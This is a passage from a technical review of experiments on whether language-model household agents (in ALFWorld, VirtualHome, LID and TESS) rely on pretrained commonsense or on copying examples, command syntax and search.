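The drop to single digits has another possible cause. ReAct's standard prompt doesn't explain ALFWorld's commands, so the model has to learn them from the examples. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (Dutta and Hsiao, 2024) describes the prompt as saying only to interact with a household and then giving two examples.

Verma and colleagues published some of the substitutions they made. For tasks that involve putting an object somewhere, they used examples of examining an object under a lamp. An agent can examine an object this way without putting anything down, so the examples probably never showed the "put" command. For heating tasks, they used examples of simply placing an object, which doesn't require the "heat" command.

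ALFWorld accepts only commands with exact wording. One correct command is "put spraybottle 2 in/on toilet 1", and household knowledge would not lead a model to write "in/on". The wording has also changed between versions. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes a prompt telling the model to write "move" because "put" doesn't work. A model could therefore have a good plan and fail because it has never seen the command.

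One of Bhambri and colleagues' transcripts fits this explanation. The task was to put a pencil on a shelf, and both examples showed a different type of task. The model found the pencil on a desk, correctly wrote that it should go on a shelf, and then went from shelf to shelf without managing to put it down. But a run with the standard examples failed in much the same way, so the missing command can't be the only cause.

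The prompt with six examples included just one of the right type, but the three models that could read such a long prompt did about as well as with two. This result fits the idea that a model needs to see each command once. It also fits copying, since a model can pick out the relevant example and ignore the rest.

Two smaller tests give the best evidence for copying. Their examples should have contained every command the new task required, so missing commands can't explain why success fell. When GPT-3.5 Instruct saw examples of putting one object somewhere and then had to do the same with two, its success fell from 52% to 9%. When it saw examples of heating an object and putting it somewhere, and then only had to put an object somewhere, its success fell from 18% to zero.

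They are still weak evidence, because they come from one 2023 model and the starting figures look odd. In Yao and colleagues' results, the best prompt succeeded on 41% of tasks that involved placing two objects, the hardest type, and 92% of tasks that involved placing one, which was among the easiest. Syntax also may not fully explain Claude's drop to 6.6%, since Bhambri and colleagues had given the Claude models extra instructions on how to write commands.

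Format alone can ruin a score. GPT-4o, a stronger model, scored zero under every condition in the 2025 version, including the standard one, because it kept writing explanations instead of commands. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 48.0% on ALFWorld with a different prompt, although the model's knowledge of kitchens was the same in both cases.

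Another limitation is that nobody can repeat the original ReAct experiment exactly, because OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 in January 2024 and Google never released PaLM's largest version to the public. Dutta and Hsiao ran ReAct on eight open models for 12 hours each. Llama 2 7B solved 4 of the 50 tasks it got through, and the version of Gemma 2 9B trained to follow instructions solved 37 of 59. In a later test, an agent using the same Gemma model sensibly guessed that a lettuce would be in the fridge, but it kept going back there after finding none.

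### What examples do in other tasks

Experiments on simpler tasks also suggest that examples can help without teaching the answer. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in worked examples with random ones, and accuracy on classification and multiple-choice tasks hardly fell. The examples still showed the model which labels were possible, what kind of text to expect and how to format an answer.

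In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Wei, Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed the labels, so that a positive film review was marked "negative". Small models mostly stuck to the usual meaning of the words. Large models were much more likely to follow the reversed labels, which means they could learn a mapping that contradicted their pretraining.

Pan and colleagues, whose definitions of task recognition and task learning appear in the first section, found a similar pattern. Even small models could recognise a familiar task from examples, and this ability improved little with more parameters or more examples, whereas task learning improved with both.

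Some of the ALFWorld results resemble those with random labels. Empty advice and failed commands make the examples worse, yet most of the models did about as well or better. But with random labels, a model that recognises the task can answer immediately, because a label like "negative" is ordinary English. A model that recognises a heating task in ALFWorld still has to learn a new notation before it can act, so the examples must provide some task learning even if the model already knows everything about heating food.

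This also makes the test with two examples of another task type hard to interpret, because it removes both the matching procedure and part of the notation. A cleaner experiment would keep those examples and add a full list of commands with their exact wording. If success recovered, the missing commands had been the problem, whereas if it stayed in single digits, the models had been relying on the procedure in the examples.

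### Renamed commands and reworded instructions in newer models

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, tested the commands separately. They renamed the commands in ALFWorld and other simulated environments to either synonyms or meaningless symbols, while the prompt still described what each command did. They compared ordinary models with copies they had fine-tuned on records of successful runs that used the original names.

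| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 45.5% | 45% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 50.5% | 49% | 45% |
| Qwen3-14B, fine-tuned | 55% | 44% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22.5% | 25% | 27% |
| Gemma 3 12B, fine-tuned | 46% | 31.5% | 13% |

The ordinary models did about as well with the new names, so a written description can teach a newer model the commands. This supports the idea that some of what ReAct's examples supplied was documentation that was otherwise missing. GPT-5-mini fell from 60% to 50% and 45% in a second version of the test, but every score in that version is a multiple of five, which suggests it used only about 20 tasks.

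Fine-tuning made the models much more dependent on the original names. When symbols replaced those names, the fine-tuned Gemma did worse than it had before fine-tuning. This means a large part of its improvement on the original test came from familiarity with ALFWorld's commands rather than better planning.

In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the instructions instead. They wrote 29 kinds of paraphrase for 226 ALFWorld instructions. For example, "Put a book in sidetable" might become "put a novel in the end table", while the simulator still called the objects "book" and "sidetable". They tested prompted models with up to 24 billion parameters and smaller models trained in ALFWorld by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

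All the models did worse, losing between 21% and 52% of their original success rates. Synonyms for objects caused most of the decline. GiGPO-7B, one of the trained agents, succeeded 89.2% of the time when the paraphrase kept the original object names and 12.1% when it didn't. Qwen3-14B, which had no ALFWorld training, fell from 77.5% to 31.7%.

When Kim and colleagues showed the trained 7-billion-parameter models a list of all the object names and asked which one matched a synonym, the models chose correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 1.2% for guessing. During the tasks, however, the trained agents often saw the right object and left it where it was. As with SaliTrap's questions, the models failed to use knowledge they could produce when asked directly.

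It is reasonable for an agent looking for a novel to hesitate over a "book", because something labelled "novel" might be in the next drawer. Kim and colleagues therefore added a small program that waits until a better match seems unlikely, then replaces the word in the instruction with the name of the closest match seen so far. This raised GiGPO-7B's success rate with synonyms from 12.1% to 57.6% without further training.

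Neither of these 2026 studies repeats the swap of task types, so they can't show whether newer models' performance would drop as much as that of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They do show that newer models can still depend heavily on exact wording, especially after training in ALFWorld. The paraphrase results are also a reason to interpret the synonym test with GPT-3.5 Turbo cautiously, because a model may fail when the words don't match even though it has learned what they mean.

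### What an ALFWorld score shows in 2026

Scores for prompted models vary too much to measure household knowledge. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model from 2025, at 60.3%. Kim and colleagues report 82.1% for Qwen3-14B, a small open model that is very unlikely to contain more household knowledge than Gemini. The two scores come from different sets of tasks. Kim and colleagues also used a forgiving setup, which showed the agent the valid commands at every step and gave it up to three more chances if it wrote one in the wrong format.

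Results for separate task types are more informative. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) tested Gemma 4 26B with ReAct. The model completed 95.8% of the tasks that involved placing one object, but none of those that involved cleaning, heating, cooling or using a lamp. Gemma's training surely gave it the knowledge that fridges cool things, and with the paper's own method, which also learns from experience, it completed 95.2% of the cooling tasks. All four task types it had failed require a command that simple placing doesn't, so the failures look more like a problem with the commands than a gap in commonsense knowledge.

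*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) found a milder version of this pattern. OpenAI's GPT Luna completed 87.5% of the tasks with one object to place but only 19.0% of the cooling tasks. It also completed 94.4% of the lamp tasks, so an extra command isn't always an obstacle. *HarnessX* (2026), which automatically revises the prompts and software around a model, found that prompt changes were enough for most of Claude Sonnet's gains on ALFWorld. GPT-5.4 also needed a component to manage its limited number of steps.

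The highest scores come from small models trained on ALFWorld itself. In *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), reinforcement learning brought Qwen2.5 to 90.1% with 1.5 billion parameters and 96.1% with 7 billion. These scores are weak evidence about commonsense from pretraining. In *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026), the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 18.7% before training and 91.8% after training with a method called GiGPO.

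Chen and Chen also wrote a script that solves all 134 tasks in unfamiliar rooms without a language model. To find a bowl, for example, it visits the kinds of places where bowls most often appeared in the training games and checks only whether a bowl is there. Once it finds the bowl, it follows a fixed template for the type of task, such as taking the object, cleaning it and putting it down. It needs an average of 9.7 of the 50 steps allowed.

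The script's frequency table replaces knowledge of where people keep things, and its templates replace knowledge of what order to do things in. A few-shot model has no such table, but two ReAct examples of the right type give it something very close to the template, and with 50 steps available it can guess the location wrong several times and still succeed. ReAct's high scores are therefore weak evidence that the model worked out the procedure for itself. Knowledge of locations may have contributed more, although systematic searching could replace much of that too.

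Chen and Chen also found that the trained 7-billion-parameter agent still completed 74.6% of the tasks when they removed every description of what it saw, because the list of valid commands includes "take bowl 1" only when the bowl is there. But when they added a false hint about where the object was, the agent went to the named place first in every task, and its success rate fell from 91.8% to 64.9%.

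## Removing pretraining and scrambling the words

The ALFWorld experiments mostly changed the examples and instructions a model received. In 2022, researchers working on LID, a household agent built on GPT-2, changed the model itself. They trained one version without pretraining. In another, they kept the pretraining but swapped every word for an unrelated one. The first change removes everything GPT-2 learned from text, while the second removes the meanings of household words and leaves the rest of the network intact.

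### How LID chooses actions

LID works in VirtualHome, but it doesn't write whole plans as GPT-3 did there. It chooses one action at a time. Each task has two to ten goals, such as putting two apples in the fridge, and the agent has 70 steps to achieve them all. Each step works as follows:

1. GPT-2 receives the goals, the agent's previous actions and a list of the objects in view, with each object's name, state and position.
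2. GPT-2 turns every item into a vector, and LID averages the vectors.
3. A new output layer uses the average to score verbs and objects. The agent takes the highest-scoring action that is valid at that moment.

The developers fine-tuned GPT-2 on up to 20,000 demonstrations. A planning program generated these using complete information about the house and a list of every action's preconditions and effects, so GPT-2 learned much of the household procedure directly from the demonstrations.

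LID replaces GPT-2's word predictions with a new output layer, which also limits how much commonsense knowledge can help. Even if GPT-2 would complete "The milk is in the" with "fridge", LID still has to learn from demonstrations to open the fridge when a task requires milk.

### Results without pretraining

The developers tested LID on familiar tasks, which had the same kinds of goals as the demonstrations, and on new combinations of goals. For example, some demonstrations involved plates and others involved the fridge, but none put a plate in the fridge. The table gives success rates after training on all 20,000 demonstrations.

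| Version | Familiar tasks | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Full LID | 87.6% | 58.2% |
| No pretraining | 90.8% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained weights frozen | 51.2% | 17.0% |
| Goals, history and observation each averaged beforehand | 74.0% | 2.0% |

The network without pretraining did slightly better on familiar tasks, but pretraining added 11.2 points on new combinations of objects. This gain is only weak evidence of commonsense knowledge, because the goal already specifies the objects, such as a plate and a fridge. The agent mainly has to combine two things it has already learned to handle.

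The developers also report that LID beat systems with simpler networks and no pretrained language model by 43.6% on new combinations. If that figure is in percentage points, like those in their other comparisons, the best of these systems scored about 14.6%. GPT-2's network scored 47.0% without pretraining, so about three quarters of the improvement would then have come from the type of network and the way it received its input.

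In the frozen version, training changed only the layers around GPT-2, leaving its knowledge intact. Success on new combinations fell to 17.0%, far below the rate for the version with no pretraining. Stored knowledge alone was not enough for this agent to do well. But the developers didn't report a version with frozen random weights, so the result doesn't show that the pretrained weights were useless.

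The last row is harder to interpret because averaging the words discards information about the task as well as word order. For example, "put the fork in the fridge and the apple on the table" and "put the apple in the fridge and the fork on the table" contain the same words, so this version represents both with the same vector.

### Replacing the words

To remove word meaning, the developers shuffled GPT-2's entire vocabulary. In their example, "put one fork on the table" became "brought wise character trees fine yet". "Fork" was always replaced by "character", so the demonstrations still contained everything needed to learn the task.

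For each word w, the network now receives E(π(w)) instead of E(w), where E(w) is the vector GPT-2 learned for w in pretraining and π is the shuffle. Its other weights start out the same, including any that help it track which words belong together. But if the shuffle maps "fork" to "character", what GPT-2 learned about the word "character" doesn't help the network with forks.

A third version replaced each word with a number, so that "grab apple" became "5 3". The model had to learn the numbers' vectors from scratch, while the rest of GPT-2 kept its pretraining. The table shows the success rate on new combinations, in percent, averaged over five runs.

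| Demonstrations | Ordinary text | Integer codes | Shuffled vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.8 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| 500 | 22.2 | 18.0 | 18.6 |
| 1,000 | 26.8 | 18.8 | 27.0 |
| 5,000 | 46.0 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| 10,000 | 58.2 | 54.6 | 55.8 |
| 20,000 | 58.2 | 57.8 | 58.8 |

Shuffling should make no difference to a network without pretraining, because every word is meaningless to it at first. Its 47.0% can therefore serve as the baseline for both vocabularies, which splits the benefit of pretraining at 20,000 demonstrations into two parts:

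benefit without word meaning = 58.8 − 47.0 = 11.8 points

benefit of word meaning = 58.2 − 58.8 = −0.6 points

The second figure is smaller than the variation between runs. With this much data, removing the household meaning did not reduce the benefit of pretraining. This is strong evidence that pretraining can help a household agent in ways unrelated to household knowledge.

However, 20,000 demonstrations are enough for the model to learn that "character" now means an object it can pick up and put on tables. The results with less data are more relevant to few-shot planning, and in those, ordinary words helped a little. The model scored 2.0 points higher with ordinary words than with the shuffled vocabulary at 100 demonstrations and 3.6 points higher at 500, but the advantage had disappeared by 1,000.

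We can't tell what share of pretraining's benefit those 3.6 points represent, because the developers reported a score for the network without pretraining only at 20,000 demonstrations. If that network had scored 4% with 500 demonstrations, pretraining would have added 18.2 points, and word meaning would account for a fifth of them. If it had scored 17%, pretraining would have added 5.2 points, and word meaning would account for more than two thirds of them.

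The integer codes fell well behind at 1,000 demonstrations, perhaps because their vectors had no pretraining. The shuffled vocabulary also kept some useful structure. GPT-2 splits "kitchencabinet" into four pieces, and if "kitchentable" shares some of them, the two names still overlap after the shuffle.

These results don't carry over directly to LLM-Planner or ReAct, because LID trained the weights of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. GPT-3 probably held more household knowledge and could use it when prompted, as its plan for giving milk to a cat suggests. A prompted model also has only a few examples from which to learn that "character" means "fork".

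### Apples in the dishwasher

LID's developers also tested it in rooms where they had placed objects at random, so that an apple might be in the dishwasher. LID again did better than the systems without a pretrained language model. But the developers didn't report how GPT-2's network did in these rooms without pretraining. That comparison matters most here because, if LID relied on commonsense from pretraining to find things, random placement should have reduced its performance more than that of the network without pretraining.

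One version of LID learned from its own practice instead of demonstrations. When an attempt failed, a hand-written program looked for anything the agent had achieved by accident. If the agent had put an apple on the kitchen table, for instance, the program saved those steps as a correct way to do that. This version succeeded in 46.7% of single-goal tasks in ordinary rooms and 32.2% in rooms with randomly placed objects.

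The 14.5-point drop suggests that the agent relied on objects being in their usual places. However, its practice rooms probably also had the usual layout, so it could have learned the locations there rather than in pretraining.

The developers also trained the same network with PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. Without demonstrations or relabelled attempts, the network never completed a task. Any knowledge GPT-2 had of kitchens didn't lead the agent to enough early successes to learn from.

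### Words also help in a world without kitchens

BabyAI, LID's other test bed, is a grid containing coloured balls, keys and boxes. A typical instruction is to put the blue key next to the purple ball, which requires no household knowledge.

The developers gave GPT-2 the grid either as a text description or through convolutional layers, which process the grid like an image. On the task of putting one object next to another, the text version succeeded 93.0% of the time after 500 demonstrations, compared with 53.6% for the convolutional version. With 1,000 demonstrations, the scores were 93.2% and 91.3%. With only 100, the text version did worse, scoring 11.1% against 17.9%.

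Familiar words can therefore reduce the number of demonstrations needed by hundreds, even when commonsense knowledge about homes is irrelevant. In the VirtualHome experiments, shuffling the vocabulary removed the meanings of "two", "on" and "inside" as well as those of "fridge" and "plate", so some of the 3.6 points at 500 demonstrations may reflect GPT-2's knowledge of English rather than its knowledge of kitchens.

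### Language pretraining for images and moving bodies

LID's results fit with other experiments in which pretraining on text helped with tasks that contain no language. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze most of GPT-2 and trained only a small part, including its input and output layers. The resulting model classified images and proteins and evaluated nested arithmetic about as well as networks trained from scratch on each task, and better than a frozen network with random weights.

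Rothermel, Li and colleagues (2021) found in *Don't Sweep your Learning Rate under the Rug* that part of this result came from a poor choice of learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. They repeated four of the tasks with the best learning rate for each version. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| GPT-2 network | Nested arithmetic | Handwritten digits | Small photos | Small photos, one pixel at a time |
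|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 | 98.0 | 61.8 | 44.2 |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 | 98.5 | 66.3 | 54.7 |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 | 98.7 | 77.8 | 62.0 |
| Fully trained from pretrained weights | 56.3 | 99.0 | 77.7 | 67.8 |

Freezing the network hurt performance, as it did for LID. But the frozen pretrained network still beat the frozen random one on every task, so pretraining on text had taught it something useful for pixels. When the whole network was trained, pretraining clearly helped only with the photos presented one pixel at a time, which form the longer sequence.

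Tasks that involve controlling a body are closer to LID's. Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022), in *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, trained networks on recordings, containing only numbers, of simulated bodies that walk, run or hop. On a scale where 0 is random movement and 100 is an expert, a network without pretraining averaged 74.7, one pretrained on Wikipedia 78.3, and GPT-2 80.1. The pretrained networks also finished training much faster. A similar network pretrained on images averaged only 3.7, so not every kind of pretraining helps.

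The improvement was less general than those averages suggest. Takagi (2022), in *On the Effect of Pre-training for Transformer in Different Modality*, repeated part of the experiment with three bodies. GPT-2 scored 79.5 on the hopping task and a model with random weights scored 67.7, but their scores were nearly equal on the other tasks. GPT-2 learned the hopping task efficiently even without seeing earlier moments, and Takagi suggests that pretraining had given it a substitute for that context.

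*Pre-training with Synthetic Data Helps Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested whether the pretraining has to use language. The researchers generated sequences of 100 meaningless symbols, in which each symbol depended only on the one before it. Over twelve sets of recordings, networks scored an average of 67.7 without pretraining, 69.9 after pretraining on Wikipedia and 73.6 after pretraining on these symbols. Even pretraining on symbols drawn at random gave better results than Wikipedia.

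Random symbols contain no grammar, facts or other patterns to learn, so pretraining may help in these tasks partly by leaving the weights in a state that makes later training easier. This could also explain part of LID's 11-point gain, but LID gained only on new combinations of goals, which suggests something more specific than easier training. Pretraining a household agent on meaningless symbols would help settle the question, but none of these studies did so.

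### Similar tests on newer models

Pretraining still makes a large difference to models that control robots directly. *StarVLA-α* (2026) kept the training procedure fixed and compared random weights with two versions of Qwen, a pretrained model that handles images and text. The model with random weights did substantially worse on every benchmark. *Rethinking VLM Representation for VLA Initialization* (2026) reports that performance fell by more than 20% on all benchmarks without pretraining. Both papers repeat LID's first comparison using modern models, but they don't separate the effect of word meanings from the other effects of pretraining.

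Other recent work supports the idea that models can learn useful general skills from data without meaning. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained models first on patterns from grids whose cells change according to fixed rules, then on text. This improved their later text prediction by up to 6%, more than starting with about ten times as much ordinary text did. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) found that the benefits of such abstract data lasted through later fine-tuning. These experiments measured general language and reasoning skills, not household planning.

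The closest equivalent to LID's shuffled vocabulary for models that learn from a prompt is a test in *ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), which replaced part of the vocabulary in the examples and the question. In one version, each word always had the same replacement, so the model could in principle work out the code. In the other, the replacement changed each time. The difference between the two scores measures how much of the code the model learned.

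Given 20 examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged 72.3% of product reviews correctly under the consistent code and 64.7% under the inconsistent one. With 50 examples, the gap grew from 7.6 to 10.1 points. On HellaSwag, which tests everyday commonsense, Qwen2.5 scored 9.5 points higher with the consistent code, but Llama scored only 2.2 points higher. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had no larger gaps than the 8B model. Models can thus learn some new word meanings from a prompt, but LID took about a thousand demonstrations and changes to its weights to recover fully.

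However, scrambling can lower a model's score for reasons other than a loss of commonsense. In *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023) gave a version of GPT-3 visual puzzles in which digits stood for the colours of a grid. It solved 85 of 800, but only 44 on average when they replaced the digits with random pieces of text. The puzzles required no household knowledge, so unfamiliar symbols alone can nearly halve a score. A household test with scrambled names therefore needs a control task that requires no household knowledge.

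The choice of replacement names also matters. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how agents discover tools, compared several kinds with Claude Opus and found that single letters worked best. Pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" led the model to treat the task as a fantasy game, and in one run it made up a hint about a "masterglyph" and several magical objects that didn't exist. The model had trouble handling random strings such as "5GOSZE6r" reliably.

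Changing the names may also fail to disguise a well-known test. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) evaluates two systems that use a language model to work out the rules of simulated worlds. With less informative names, one system, Pinductor, earned lower rewards, while the other lost less and sometimes improved. Yet in 48 of Pinductor's 50 runs with the new names, the output still mentioned MiniGrid, a public collection of grid worlds, by name. These mentions don't prove that the model used what it remembered about MiniGrid, but leakage remains a possible explanation even after the names have changed.

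## Commonsense as a guide for search

LID's shuffled vocabulary removed the meaning of every word at once, so it couldn't isolate the effect of any one kind of household knowledge. A narrower test is possible when an ordinary search algorithm does the planning and the language model supplies only particular beliefs, such as where an egg is likely to be. The experimenter can then replace those beliefs with uninformed ones and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Removing re-planning from LLM-Planner in ALFRED was a less specific test, because it removed the matching of object names along with the guesses about locations.

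### How guesses become a plan

Zhao, Lee and Hsu (2023), in *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, built such a system in VirtualHome. The tasks involve moving one or more objects, such as putting an apple in the fridge. The agent sees only the room it is in and can't see inside closed containers.

The system uses GPT-3.5 in two ways. First, it gives the model lists of the rooms, containers and surfaces in the apartment and asks questions such as "what are the possible positions of apple?" It asks each question several times, counts how often each place comes up and converts the counts into probabilities. Places that never come up get 0.001, so a wrong guess doesn't rule out the true location. If the agent looks somewhere and doesn't find the object, the system sets that place's probability to zero and rescales the rest.

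GPT-3.5's second job is to suggest the next actions, given the goal, the actions so far and the visible objects.

Monte Carlo tree search then combines the beliefs and the suggestions. Before each real action, it runs many imagined attempts. Each one draws a location for every object from the beliefs, tries a series of actions and records whether they reach the goal. After a history h of actions and observations, the search tries the action a with the highest value of

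Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (N(h, a) + 1)

Q is the average reward the action has received in imagined attempts so far. N(h) is the number of attempts that reached this point, and N(h, a) is the number of those that continued with a. The term π(a | h) is larger for actions that resemble GPT-3.5's suggestions, and the constant c sets how strongly those suggestions influence the choice.

### One step with numbers

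The apartment has 8 kinds of container and 12 kinds of surface, so an egg could be in 20 kinds of place. Suppose, to use invented figures, that GPT-3.5 answers "fridge" 80% of the time and "kitchen counter" 20% of the time. The agent then walks into the kitchen and sees no egg on the counter.

| | GPT-3.5's belief | Uniform belief |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the fridge at the start | 0.80 / 1.018 = 0.79 | 1/20 = 0.05 |
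| Probability after seeing the empty counter | 0.80 / 0.818 = 0.98 | 1/19 = 0.05 |
| Imagined attempts with the egg in the fridge, out of 100 | 98 | 5 |

With GPT-3.5's belief, opening the fridge leads to an egg in nearly every simulated attempt. Opening the fridge or anything else usually doesn't lead to one under the uniform belief, so the search has little basis for choosing between actions.

The suggestions affect which actions the search tries first. Let c be 1, and let π be 0.5 for opening the fridge and 0.05 for opening the dishwasher. After 16 attempts that included neither action, the second part of the formula is 0.5 × 4 / 1 = 2.0 for the fridge and 0.05 × 4 / 1 = 0.2 for the dishwasher, so the fridge comes first. If the next nine attempts all open the fridge and earn no reward, the values become 0.5 × 5 / 10 = 0.25 and 0.05 × 5 / 1 = 0.25. A bad suggestion therefore delays the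 search but doesn't keep it from trying other actions.

*Object Search in Partially-Known Environments via LLM-informed Model-based Planning and Prompt Selection* (2026) separates belief from decision even more clearly. The language model supplies only the probability that a container holds the object, and a planner weighs it against the number of steps needed to check that container. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.7 that an egg is in the fridge and 0.3 that it is in a cabinet, and that checking the fridge takes 10 steps and checking the cabinet takes 2. Starting with the fridge takes 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 10.6 steps on average, and starting with the cabinet takes 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. The planner therefore checks the cabinet first, although the egg is more likely to be in the fridge.

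### What the beliefs were worth

Zhao and colleagues removed each part in turn and measured the success rate on tasks with one object to move, in an apartment that also appeared in the training data.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 91.4% |
| Uniform beliefs about locations | 3.2% |
| No suggested actions | 0% |
| Agent can see everything | 94.0% |

Replacing the location beliefs lowered the score by 88.2 points, the largest effect of household knowledge measured so far in this report. Full information added only 2.6 points over GPT-3.5's guesses.

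As in the invented table in the first section, most of the success needs both parts. Removing the suggestions lowers success by 91.4 points and removing the beliefs lowers it by 88.2. These drops add up to almost twice the total, so the 88.2 points can't be attributed to the beliefs alone. Both parts also come from the same model, and a suggestion such as "walk to the fridge" already contains a guess about location. Replacing the beliefs therefore doesn't remove everything GPT-3.5 learned about where people keep apples.

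The 88-point loss also depends on the search. An agent that opened every container in turn would eventually find the apple without knowing anything about apples, so much of the loss must come from how poorly this particular search performs with a vague belief.

There are two further reasons for caution. The simulator placed objects where VirtualHome's developers thought they belonged, so conventional guesses scored well. The prompt also contained three worked examples. According to the supplement to *Large Language Models as Commonsense Knowledge for Large-Scale Task Planning*, one of them gave the possible positions of a strawberry as inside the fridge and on the kitchen table. GPT-3.5 could have copied that answer for an apple. The other two examples were soap and a water cup, so it would have needed more knowledge for a radio or a sports ball.

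The supplement also describes a search in which GPT-3.5 wrongly predicted that an apple would be on the bedroom nightstand or the coffee table, so the agent visited both before it tried the kitchen. Most failures had a different cause, though. GPT-3.5 often suggested impossible actions, such as walking to a fork the agent couldn't see, or opening and closing the microwave repeatedly.

### When a model of the world is easier to use than a policy

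A policy maps a situation directly to the next action, as GPT-3.5 does when it plans without search. Zhao and colleagues found that their combined system beat such policies by a wide margin on complex, unfamiliar tasks. They explain this with the principle of minimum description length, by which the better of two methods that fit the evidence is the one that takes less information to write down. A method with a shorter description requires less learning and is more likely to work in new cases.

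In a home with 80 movable objects and 20 places to put them, a list of where each object usually is has 80 entries. There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 tasks that move one object, and about 1.26 million that move two. A policy that stored a separate answer for every task would need a very large table, while a search algorithm could use the same 80 entries for all of them. Zhao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to multiplication and travel planning.

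Language models don't store their policies as tables, and a model that splits a two-object task into two simple ones avoids most of the growth. Still, the argument is useful for identifying a kind of commonsense that a model could plausibly get from text. Sentences that mention milk in fridges are far more common than sentences that describe moving the milk to the table and then the toothbrush to the bathroom cabinet.

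### How long the advantage lasts

A good guess about an unfamiliar house should matter less as the agent gets to know the house. *O-STaR* (2026) measured this in three simulated households by comparing an agent given a language model's beliefs with one given uniform beliefs. Both agents updated their beliefs as they searched.

After 50 searches, the agent had succeeded in 65–71% of them with the model's beliefs and 38–41% with uniform beliefs. Over the whole test, the advantage shrank to 2.1–2.6 points. Commonsense about locations thus helped in roughly the same way as more experience in the same house would have. It would have to help in this way to explain success with few examples.

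The model's guesses didn't have to be very good, because even guesses that are usually wrong can be far better than none. Before any learning, its first choice was right for 44.4% of 27 kinds of object in one household, 29.6% in another and 18.5% in the third, so homes evidently differ a lot.

A uniform guess is a weak baseline, however, because a crude rule might also beat it. *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation* (2026) includes in its comparisons the rule that objects lie within 15 centimetres of a wall. If a model's beliefs can't beat that rule, they add little of practical use. In *Large-Language-Model-Guided State Estimation for Partially Observable Task and Motion Planning* (2026), the model also supplies beliefs about which objects belong together, and it separates out objects found all over a house, such as doorknobs and light switches.

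A language model's commonsense about where to find objects is useless when they are placed at random, as in TEACh, a benchmark in which the agent works from a dialogue and a potato may start in the garbage bin. The planner in *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) therefore ignores this commonsense and uses only locations mentioned in the dialogue.

### Four jobs for the model in TESS

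Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TESS*, gave the language model more to do, but divided the work so that they could examine each part. Their system uses versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o for four jobs:

1. **Translation.** The model turns the instruction into conditions that a program can check, such as "plate 245 is clean" and "plate 245 is on the coffee table".
2. **Exploration.** It picks the next room or container to look in until the agent has seen every object the task needs.
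3. **Simulation.** It writes short Python functions that state when each type of action is possible and what the action changes. It does this once for the whole experiment.
4. **Filtering.** During the search, it discards actions that are possible but pointless, such as closing a cabinet right after opening it.

The search runs on the simulated house, and the agent acts only once it has a complete plan. The search always extends the unfinished plan with the lowest value of

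f = number of steps so far + 3 × number of unmet conditions

A plan's score is its number of steps plus 3 for each condition left to meet, where 3 is a rough estimate of the steps needed to meet one condition. A six-step plan with one condition left scores 6 + 3 = 9, so it ranks ahead of a four-step plan with two conditions left, which scores 4 + 6 = 10.

Exploration is the job closest to Zhao and colleagues' location beliefs, but using GPT-4o-mini to guide it did not affect success, because the agent kept looking until it had found everything. The search took 19.9 steps when GPT-4o-mini chose where to look and 66.6 steps when the choice was random. The same kind of knowledge therefore made a difference of 88 points in Zhao and colleagues' system and about 47 steps in this one. Some of the 47 steps may be due to hints in the prompt that the target is usually in a closed container and that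 the model should choose a container rather than a room when looking for small objects. The benchmark also placed objects according to VirtualHome's rules about what goes where.

The model's filter reduced the number of search steps more than it raised the success rate. Within a limit of 500 search steps, a search that tried the shortest plans first completed 64.4% of tasks. Using f to order the plans raised this to 78.5%, and adding the filter raised it to 80.0%. The filter also cut the average number of search steps from 112 to 55. In a smaller test, there were on average 175,800 possible actions at the first step. Keeping only those that involved the task's objects left 83, checking preconditions left 4, and applying the model's filter left 2.

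Xu and colleagues replaced the model's translation and simulation with correct versions instead of removing them, because the search can't run without a goal or a set of rules.

| Goals | Action rules | Limit on search steps | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | Written by the model | 500 | 80.0% |
| Correct | Written by the model | 500 | 82.0% |
| Correct | Correct | 500 | 92.5% |
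| Correct | Correct | none | 100% |

These figures measure the model's errors, not its contribution. The biggest gap, 10.5 points, comes from the rules about actions. The model's rules left out, for instance, that an agent with both hands full can't operate anything else, that a running dishwasher won't open and that an appliance must be plugged in before it can be switched on. All three are preconditions, which also caused most of the problems for smaller models in VirtualHome. The model's rules were otherwise mostly right, although its prompt explained the important rules of the simulator and included two functions written by hand.

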